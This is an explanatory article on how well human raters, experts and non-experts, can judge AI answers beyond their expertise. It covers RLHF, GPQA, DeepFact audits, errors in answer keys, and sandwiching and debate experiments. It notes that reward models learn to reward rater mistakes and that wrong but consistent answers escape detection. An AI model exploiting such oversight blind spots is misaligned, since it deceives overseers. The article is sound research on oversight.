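# Human raters' accuracy when judging AI answers beyond their own expertise

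## What it means to rate an answer one could not have produced

Human raters are people who judge a model's answers by marking them right or wrong, scoring them, or picking the better of two. Most raters know enough about the subject to judge answers to everyday questions. But people also ask models about medicine, law, mathematics and chemistry, and many of those who rate these answers could not have produced them.

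A historian who rates model answers for a company might get an organic chemistry question about which compound mainly forms when hydrogen bromide reacts with propene in the presence of peroxides. The model answers 2-bromopropane and cites Markovnikov's rule, a textbook rule about where the bromine atom attaches. The historian looks the rule up, finds that it exists and that the model has applied it properly, and marks the answer right. The answer is wrong because peroxides make the reaction run by a different route, and the main product is 1-bromopropane. What the historian read about the rule was accurate, but she missed an exception to it, and only someone who knew some chemistry would have seen the word "peroxides" as a reason to look for one.

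The historian is a non-expert here, meaning a rater without training in the question's field, however skilled she is in others. The textbook's product is the known answer, meaning an answer established independently of the rater, so her verdict can be scored against it.

Developers and researchers use verdicts like hers to train models, to rank them, and to argue that they are safe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training method of that name (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect raters' choices between pairs of answers. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts how likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring answer, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−gap), so a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88%. The first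 model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, and it has learned to give high scores to whatever they favoured, including answers they favoured by mistake.

RLHF is now only one part of this later stage of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train on the result of that check. Human raters probably now get a harder mix of questions than they used to, because they are no longer needed for the easily checked ones.

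The best-known example of ranking models by human ratings is the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Arguments for safety are more formal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a definition close to the one in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists structured expert judgment as one kind of evidence for a safety case, along with test results and data from real use. A rater's verdict can serve as such evidence only under certain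 conditions, including that somebody has measured how often such raters accept wrong answers.

### Finding, judging and choosing

Finding an answer, judging someone else's answer, and choosing the better of two answers are separate tasks, and a person can be good at one and poor at another.

Judging an answer can be far easier than finding one. Someone asked for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may need a while to find them, but can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. The previous such number to be factored, in 2020, reportedly took months and tens of thousands of computers. Confirming Lu's result takes a single division, according to Scientific American's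 *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

People can sometimes check an AI model's answer even when they could not have produced it. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a function built from polynomials has an inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how short the check is. The counterexample is a function that fits into one social media post. A reader computes one determinant, sees that it is −2 everywhere, and confirms that the function sends several different points to the same place.

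Both checks work no matter who found the answer or how, but the rater has to know how to do them. A historian can check an answer by multiplying, but probably not by computing a determinant, since few historians remember how.

Many tasks lack a check of this kind. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, orders tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that takes seconds to propose takes years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem. Tests with known answers depend on this preparation, because experts have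 done the hard checking beforehand.

John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the broader intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. People who hold this intuition tend to have in mind problems like factoring, which belong to a class that computer scientists define, roughly, by how easy a solution is to check. That supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier among problems that are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

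One commenter under the post replied that everyday delegation mostly works anyway, since people review papers more easily than they write them and can usually confirm a security flaw in code once somebody points it out. Another answered that confirming the absence of flaws is much harder. Both points seem right, but raters usually have the harder job, because marking an answer right means claiming that it has no serious fault, and normally nobody has pointed one out for them to check.

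*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in mathematics. Producing a solution shows that one exists, but someone who reports that there is none may not have looked hard enough. The same problem arises with a summary of the research literature. The rater can check its statements by reading the papers it cites. To check that it leaves out no important paper, she has to search the field herself, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

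The facts that would show whether a diagnosis is right may not exist yet when a rater judges it. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C, whom one physician diagnoses with uncomplicated influenza. Two days later the fever is higher, and a chest X-ray ordered by a second physician shows pneumonia. The first physician may have missed a sign of pneumonia, or there may have been none to find because the disease developed between the visits. A rater who had only the first day's notes could have judged the influenza diagnosis carefully, accepted it for good reasons, and still been wrong.

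*LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties for which human judgment is itself the truth from those for which the truth is independent of what people think. Whether a joke is funny is the first kind, so asking a person is easy and nearly conclusive. What forms in a flask of propene is the second kind, so a rater's verdict is only evidence, and its strength has to be measured.

The remaining task, choosing between two answers, is the usual one in RLHF. Lambert credits much of RLHF's success to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plausible for most of what people ask of a chatbot. But he also notes that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct in any absolute sense. If the historian sees one answer that names 2-bromopropane and another that names plain propane, she can sensibly prefer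 one even though both are wrong, so her choice doesn't mean that the answer is right.

Accuracy scores also mean different things when raters compare two answers and when they judge one. If exactly one of two answers is right, guessing picks it half the time, so 60% accuracy is a little better than chance. But a rater who judges single answers with 60% accuracy would do better to accept them all if the model is right more than 60% of the time.

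### What an acceptance is worth

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a rater makes, so two rates are needed. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that raters accept as right, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept. A rater who accepts every answer has a perfect true positive rate but the worst possible false positive rate.

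Physicians have long faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, and the standard tool carries over. (Their "sensitivity" is the true positive rate, and their "specificity" is 100% minus the false positive rate.) The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how strongly an acceptance supports the answer being right. *Bayes at the Bedside* (2026) gives the rule for using it, which for ratings reads:

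odds after an acceptance = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Even odds are 1, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4.

Suppose a model has written 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and raters accept 80 of the right ones. How strongly an acceptance indicates that an answer is right then depends on how many of the wrong ones they also accept.

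| Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Right answers among those accepted | Probability that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 80 of 85 | 94% |
| 40% | 2 | 80 of 120 | 67% |
| 65% | 1.23 | 80 of 145 | 55% |

*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale for medical tests, on which a likelihood ratio above 10 is large and often conclusive, 2 to 5 is small, and 1 to 2 is minimal. The raters in the bottom row recognise four out of five right answers, but their acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 55%.

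The chance that an accepted answer is right also depends on the starting odds. If the model is right 90% of the time, the starting odds are 9, and acceptance by a rater with a ratio of only 2 raises them to 18, or about 95%. This is higher than the top row of the table, but nearly all of it comes from the model's accuracy. If the questions are so hard that the model is right only 10% of the time, an answer accepted by a rater with a ratio of 16 still has only a 64% chance of being right.

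A rater's false positive rate also depends on which wrong answers she sees, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait. The historian would surely reject the claim that propene and hydrogen bromide make table salt. A test full of mistakes like that would give her a low false positive rate, but it would be a poor guide to how well she would judge answers involving peroxides.

### The deference baseline

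If a model is right 80% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 80% of the time, without reading any of them. This accuracy is the deference baseline. Raters may well know they can use this strategy. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), for instance, the instructions to participants stated that the AI's answer was correct most of the time, but not all of the time.

Relative to this baseline, a rater gains a point for every wrong answer she catches and loses one for every right answer she rejects. If she only matches the baseline, she has rejected as many right answers as wrong ones and has not improved overall accuracy.

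Raters can easily do worse than the baseline of accepting every answer. If the raters in the middle row of the table judge 100 answers, 80 of them right, they catch 12 of the 20 wrong answers but also reject 16 of the right ones. Their accuracy is 76%, four points below the baseline, even though their acceptances still carry a likelihood ratio of 2. The raters in the top row catch 19 wrong answers, reject the same 16 right ones, and reach 83%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would fall to about 81%, because there would be fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. As models improve, raters therefore have to reject a smaller share of right answers just to match the accuracy of accepting everything.

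In some experiments, raters must give their own final answer instead of judging whether the model's is correct. The baseline stays the same, but it is harder to beat when there are more than two possible answers, because a rater who sees that the model is wrong must still work out the right answer.

A rater whose accuracy only matches the baseline can still give useful individual verdicts. Suppose she rejects 20 of the same 100 answers, 10 of them wrong and 10 right. Her accuracy is 80%, the same as the baseline. But 70 of the 80 answers she accepts (87.5%) are right, and half of those she rejects are wrong. A company that sent her rejections to a chemist would find half of the model's mistakes by checking a fifth of its answers. A rater who accepted everything would have the same accuracy but a likelihood ratio of 1.

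## How often non-experts and experts are right on tests with known answers

One way to estimate how well people can judge answers in a field is to see how often they can answer its questions themselves. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a test of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in these fields wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that people without the training couldn't find the answers by searching the web. Other experts in the same field then answered them, as did non-experts who had doctoral-level training in a different science and could use the web freely. The non-experts got 34% right and the experts 65%, according to LabIndex, a third-party index of benchmarks.

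The non-experts seem to have tried hard. One of the test's makers writes in NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* that three non-experts attempted each question and spent over 35 minutes on it on average, partly because right answers earned large bonuses.

With four options, guessing alone scores 25%. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, her expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives:

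k = (score − 25%) / 75%

A score of 34% then means knowing 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means knowing about 53%. The experts' raw score was about twice the non-experts', but by this measure the experts knew more than four times as many answers.

The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, which is probably wrong here. Non-experts who knew none of the answers but could rule out one wrong option on every question would score 33%, almost exactly what the actual non-experts scored. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also notes that question writers designed the wrong options to attract non-experts. Someone who falls for them does worse than someone who guesses at random. The 12% is therefore a rough estimate, but on any reading, trained scientists with half an hour and a search engine did only a little better than guessing.

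The experts' 65% probably understates what they knew, because some of the questions were faulty. In a quarter of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert's comments described a mistake the expert had made. Counting these cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. The other 26% includes both mistakes that the experts didn't recognise and questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer. If all of the 26% came from bad questions, the experts' accuracy on the sound questions would be 65/74, or about 88%.

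### The Diamond subset

GPQA comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions. The experts' 65% comes from the largest, which holds everything the makers collected before filtering, according to the NYU post. Most reported model scores come from the smallest, called Diamond.

GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear, demonstrable mistake. No more than one of the three non-experts could have answered correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026).

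Because of this rule, the non-experts' scores on Diamond can't be used to measure their general ability. The rule removes every question that two or three of them got right, so their recorded score can't exceed 33%, however much they know. Suppose each non-expert had a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. Their recorded score on the remaining questions would be 27%, while a new group of equal ability would score 60% on the same questions. Non-experts who guessed at random would have a recorded score of 17%, which is below chance.

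Researchers often overlook how the rule for selecting Diamond questions affects human scores. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for testing such agents, both give 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond. The 34% can't be the original non-experts' score on that subset, because the rule caps their score at one in three. The rule also raises the experts' score, since it favours questions they got right. LabIndex lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond.

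Even the unfiltered 34% applies only to questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Non-experts would surely do better on the science questions that people usually ask a chatbot.

Models now score higher than both groups. When Vals AI, which tests models, last updated its Diamond ranking on September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. In the same ranking, GPT-3.5 scored 31% and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores leave little room for improvement. For a rater judging the leading model's answers to these questions, the deference baseline would therefore be about 95%.

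### Specialists checking AI research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists judge statements that a model had written, which is closer to a rater's task than answering questions, as GPQA's experts did. The statements came from deep research reports, which are long surveys of the scientific literature that AI agents write after searching the web. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single hard claim can take hours to check.

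The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in areas where she had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three AI systems wrote reports in reply, and she chose the three reports she felt most confident checking. She then judged about 40 claims per report. The researchers favoured claims that were central to a report's argument or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful.

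Among these claims the researchers hid 143 whose status they already knew. They made 120 of them false by altering real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes that they had seen research agents make:

- They swapped two citations, so that each paper got the credit for the other's finding about antibiotic resistance in soil.
- They changed a rate of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.
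- They took a study in which persistence was one of several factors in language learners' listening scores, and made persistence the primary factor.

The other 23 were narrow, true claims with explicit citations. A model and then a person had compared each claim with its cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

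Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the specialists didn't know that most of the hidden claims were false. Only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported.

The totals also put limits on the false positive rate. The specialists made 56 mistakes, at most 23 of them on true claims, so they accepted between 33 (28%) and 56 (47%) of the 120 false claims. The likelihood ratio of their acceptances is at most about 2.1, which assumes they accepted every true claim. An acceptance from a specialist in the right field, with money at stake, was therefore weak evidence that the claim was true.

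There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figure. The test used 15 reports, three per specialist, which implies only five specialists. The planted mistakes were deliberately subtle, and cruder ones would have been easier to catch. But the score counts only verdicts, so a specialist who rejected a false claim for a bad reason still got the point.

### Auditing disputes raised by AI agents

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists reconsider their verdicts with the help of AI agents. Wherever an agent disagreed with the current verdict, it gave its evidence and reasoning, and the specialist changed the verdict if they judged this stronger than the existing justification. The researchers call the protocol Audit-then-Score. It consisted of the unaided round and three audits, each using a stronger agent than the one before. The specialists knew that both the agents' verdicts and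 their own could be wrong, but not how good the agents were.

| Round | Agent | Specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims | Agent's own accuracy on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | none | 60.8% | |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 83.4% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 87.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as unaided judges. But specialists would also have improved by simply adopting a good agent's verdicts, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much they contributed.

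The first audit gives a partial answer. The agent alone was right on 104 of the hidden claims (73%). The specialists were right on 115 with its help, 28 more than they had been unaided. Copying the agent on every claim would have raised their score by 17, and their own judgment added the other 11. They were fairly good at telling when to change their minds. They switched on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their answer on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and the agent was wrong.

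Both had been wrong on the remaining 16 claims, and all 16 stayed wrong. Correcting them required a better agent. Better agents probably account for most of the rise in the two later audits, since the specialists' accuracy stayed only a few points above the agents' own. This comparison is loose because the agents' scores cover all 621 claims in the test set and rest on labels that the agents helped to revise. The gain may not require human expertise. When the researchers had one agent audit another, the result was again more accurate than the audited agent alone, so some of the benefit seems to come from combining two sources that make different mistakes.

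The experiment also had no control group that rechecked its verdicts without an agent, so a second look alone might have fixed some mistakes. The three audits added about 50% to the hours the specialists had spent unaided, and some claims came up more than once.

I'd expect the agents to account for most of the thirty points all the same.

The unaided specialists already had the reports, the web and a financial reason to be careful, but they had nobody to point to a particular sentence and say what was wrong with it.

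### Experts on laboratory problems

Experts can also score poorly on problems from their own work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test from problems that virologists had encountered in the lab. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to the areas they considered their strongest. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) notes that the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered.

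The test now has 279 questions, down from 322. SecureBio has a similar test on human pathogens. On that test, a score of 31% beats the median expert answering questions in their own area, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Virologists' error rate of four in five on this test doesn't show how often they are wrong in their work, because SecureBio removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left the hard ones. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, so a low score partly reflects disagreement among virologists. SecureBio saw a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and in its post it raises the problem of measuring progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

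Accuracy also depends heavily on the format of the question. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, a test about errors in published laboratory protocols, experts average 79%, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that people had to supply the fix themselves, and 19 PhD scientists had a median score of 42%, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Much of the 37-point gap is probably because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, although different people took the two versions and guessing inflates multiple-choice scores.

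### Wrong answers in the answer key

All of these scores depend on the known answers being right, but a good many of those answers are wrong on very hard tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the questions were chosen. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went forward. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions, which then went to human reviewers.

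A filter like this raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models answer 80% correctly. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the models get wrong. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because even a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and the reviewers have to find them.

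The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and found about 29% wrong or misleading. According to the article, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

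Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger audit in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 undecided, often for lack of the right specialist or an authoritative source. Some of the repairs changed only the worked solution, not the answer. Among the questions that failed the first check, about 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine had an invalid answer, nearly always because it was incorrect.

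One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. The answer marked correct was "less than always," because of small rounding differences between computations on the hardware. But the question was about the theory, in which the answer is "always."

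On questions whose wording or answer the auditors changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained about as much. Many of the models' earlier "mistakes" must have been correct answers, or reasonable answers to badly worded questions. But the auditors used models' answers as part of their evidence, so the new answer key may be somewhat biased towards the answers models tend to give.

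GPQA's key appears to be better, though it has errors too. The NYU post estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in Diamond are sound, and its author guesses that the share is near the top of that range. According to LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% may be invalid. Agreement among experts doesn't rule out a faulty question, because an expert can pick the keyed option for the wrong reason. One physics question had a wrong formula, and a reviewer found that it also misused a technical term. Another expert, who admitted to a careless mistake on the question, still agreed with the key and said that a solver could have found the right option by elimination. An outside physicist could also tell which option was correct. A model can do the same, so if 8% of the questions are invalid, a score of 95% partly reflects skill at predicting the question writers'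 mistakes.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses statistical patterns in models' answers to find suspicious questions, but it treats GPQA's answer key as correct, on the grounds that non-experts can't reliably settle disputes about it.

Labels that experts produce by judging AI answers can also be wrong. In ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers to experts' questions, annotators marked each sentence for factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues' checking agent disagreed with 90 of 200 such labels. The researchers set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim and gave 30 of the rest to experts in the closest fields, who saw neither verdict and could use search engines and language models. These experts agreed with the agent on 28 of the 30. Scoring a rater against the original labels would therefore have counted some correct verdicts as errors.

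### From answering to judging

GPQA and the virology test measure how well people answer questions, while a rater has to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Estimating a rater's accuracy from these test scores requires an assumption about how she works. Suppose she answers the question first and accepts the model's answer only if it matches her own. Her true positive rate then equals her accuracy at answering. If her mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, her false positive rate is a third of her error rate.

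| GPQA group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 34% | 22% | 1.5 |
| Experts | 65% | 12% | 5.6 |

These ratios are probably too high for this way of working, because a plausible wrong option can mislead both the rater and the model, and questions that models get wrong are often hard for people too. But few raters work this way. Most read the model's explanation, which may contain a contradiction that reveals the mistake or may persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Scores from people answering questions themselves can't show which happens more often.

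Expert accuracy also depends heavily on who counts as an expert. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%. One scored 94.1% on questions in his own speciality. At least five of the eight chose the answer in the key on 94.0% of the questions, so a majority vote did about as well as that chemist did in his speciality. When two or three chemists missed a question, they usually picked different wrong options, which suggests individual gaps in knowledge more than shared misconceptions.

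The relevant speciality can be very narrow. In a pilot for DeepFact, researchers who trained language models by reinforcement learning checked reports about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Both topics concern language models, but the researchers were often slower and made more errors than on their own topic. Retrieval researchers had the same trouble with reports about reinforcement learning. Seniority didn't make up for this, as faculty often knew the fine details less well than PhD students. Adding a second annotator from a neighbouring speciality helped less than Huang and colleagues had expected, because the second often deferred to the first, which raised agreement between them without making them more accurate. The eight chemists had answered blind, which is probably why pooling their answers worked.

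## Experiments in which people judge a model's answer

Raters usually read the model's answer before they have settled on one of their own. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying this situation with a method known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts assess the results only at the end. The non-experts can stand in for experts in a future where models know more than anyone.

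Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using the answer keys of two existing tests in place of the experts. The tests were MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each test. They answered 100 four-option questions while chatting freely with a model, then a different 100 on their own.

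| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times for each question and used a reward model to pick one version. People who worked with the model still scored about ten points higher than they would have by always accepting the answers this method produced.

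The figures leave out the top scorer on each test. These two people scored 84% and 89% alone, better than the model, so they weren't the non-experts the experiment required. That leaves four people per test, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing high scorers makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which raters normally don't. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work, although they could have learned the most useful lessons in the first few questions.

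The model also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

The participants said they had learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. They also described ways of testing its answers. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake couldn't carry over. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

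Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts from *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate on the questions where they sent none. When the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, the gap was wider, at 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the others.

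The message counts don't prove this, because people presumably talk longest about the questions they find hardest. But the strategy would have been enough to produce the result. By the guessing formula applied earlier to GPQA, a score of 57% on four-option questions means knowing about 43% of the answers. Someone who answers those herself and copies the model on everything else scores

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

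where k is the share of answers she knows and m is the model's accuracy on the rest. If m is the model's plain score of 57%, the total is 76%, and the participants got 75%. The close match is partly luck. The model was probably worse than usual on questions that people didn't know, and people aren't always sure what they know. Still, no skill at cross-examination is needed to explain the MMLU result.

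The strategy fits the story questions less well. Nobody had five minutes to read a story and form an opinion, and the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. A non-expert can also make a real check by confirming that a quotation appears in the text.

If the participants did answer what they knew and defer on the rest, they caught the model's mistakes only on questions they could have answered themselves. This strategy improves accuracy over always deferring to the model by k × (1 − m), where k is the share of questions the rater can answer and m is the model's accuracy. The gain is 18 points for the MMLU participants, but would be about 2 points with a model that is right 95% of the time. On questions where the rater knows nothing, k is zero, so there is no gain.

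### Conversations about law, surgery and Lojban

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know. In the first, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific each answered one question on contract law, one on evidence law, one on surgery and one on Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options. The researchers had put every question to the model, and they gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it hadn't, so the deference baseline was 75%.

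Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then questioned the chatbot, without using the web, and gave a final probability. They took a median of about seven minutes per question. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and passed on the tricks that Bowman's participants had found useful.

The chatbot was GPT-3.5. It appears as GPT-4 in one passage of the 2025 preprint, but as GPT-3.5 in the preprint's method description and appendix and in the version published in 2026.

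The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55%, barely above chance, to 71%, but participants would have done better by copying the model. This outcome is common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In those experiments, when an AI system alone outperformed people alone, people working with the system typically did worse than the system alone.

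The 71% combines two different figures. On the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong, participants gave the right answer 72 times, or 37.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. On the other 576 questions, the overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time. If participants' answers are treated as verdicts on the model's original answers, the true positive rate is about 82% and the false positive rate is up to 62.5%, since some of the 120 failures may have been people who stayed undecided. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, so a participant's acceptance of an answer raised the probability that it was right from 75% to about 80%.

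Even the 37.5% is generous. Recchia and colleagues read through the 72 conversations in which participants had ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong:

- In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to the correct answer by itself, and the participant only had to agree.
- In 12, the participant had probably misread the scale, had looked the answer up, already knew it, or had learned nothing useful from the chatbot.
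- In the remaining 40, the participant had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, had worked out the answer by approaching it from different angles, or both.

Participants clearly earned a correct verdict on only 40 of the 192 questions (21%). Their main clue was contradictions, which a wrong but consistent model would not produce. Recchia and colleagues expect this way of catching mistakes to work less well as models improve, which seems right.

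Participants distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers, but on average they became more confident in both. Over a typical conversation, the odds they gave to the model's original answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. To judge wrong answers accurately, they needed to lower those odds.

### Reading arguments for both answers

Before the conversation, half of these participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. This resembles debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, but is simpler. The participants who read the arguments scored 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the deference baseline. The others scored 69%, which is clearly below it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

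On the questions that the model got wrong, however, the readers of both arguments did significantly better than the others, and they seemed to do no worse on the questions it got right. The overall scores differed by four points, or about 15 answers in a group of 96 people. If all 15 were on the 96 questions that the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions would have been roughly 45% with the arguments and 30% without.

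This is the most encouraging result in the paper. A plausible explanation is that someone who knows no contract law can't easily think of the objection to a wrong answer, and the argument for the other side supplies one. The specialists who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues also improved once an agent gave them evidence against a particular verdict.

There are two reasons for caution. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so somebody should repeat it. The arguments also seem to have made participants more sceptical in general. The odds they gave the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group, and their final probabilities were less accurate overall. Such scepticism would do more harm with a more accurate model.

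### Twenty minutes of web research

People have little chance to check an answer in seven minutes with a chatbot and no outside sources. In their second and main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time, more money and access to the web. They hired 106 British freelancers on Upwork, paid them $17.50 a question, and gave each of them 48 two-option questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their own probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised the probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so the baseline was again 75%.

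Some of the questions were easy to check. One was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, which, according to GPT-4's explanation, meant crying in one and screaming in the other. Anyone could look up both words in an online dictionary. The legal questions were harder to check this way, because a reader who finds the relevant rule still has to know how courts apply it.

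Participants' final accuracy was 74%. Half of them had also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to test its answer, and this group scored 73%. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A score of 74% is about 35.5 questions out of 48, half a question fewer than a participant would have got by copying GPT-4 throughout. This means participants rejected about one right answer for every wrong answer they caught, so 20 minutes of work on each question, or 16 hours per person, did not improve their accuracy overall.

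Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores were far more spread out. The two best got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, while two others got 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone in it. To reach 88%, someone who saw GPT-4's answers would have had to catch at least six of its 12 mistakes, plus one more for each right answer they rejected.

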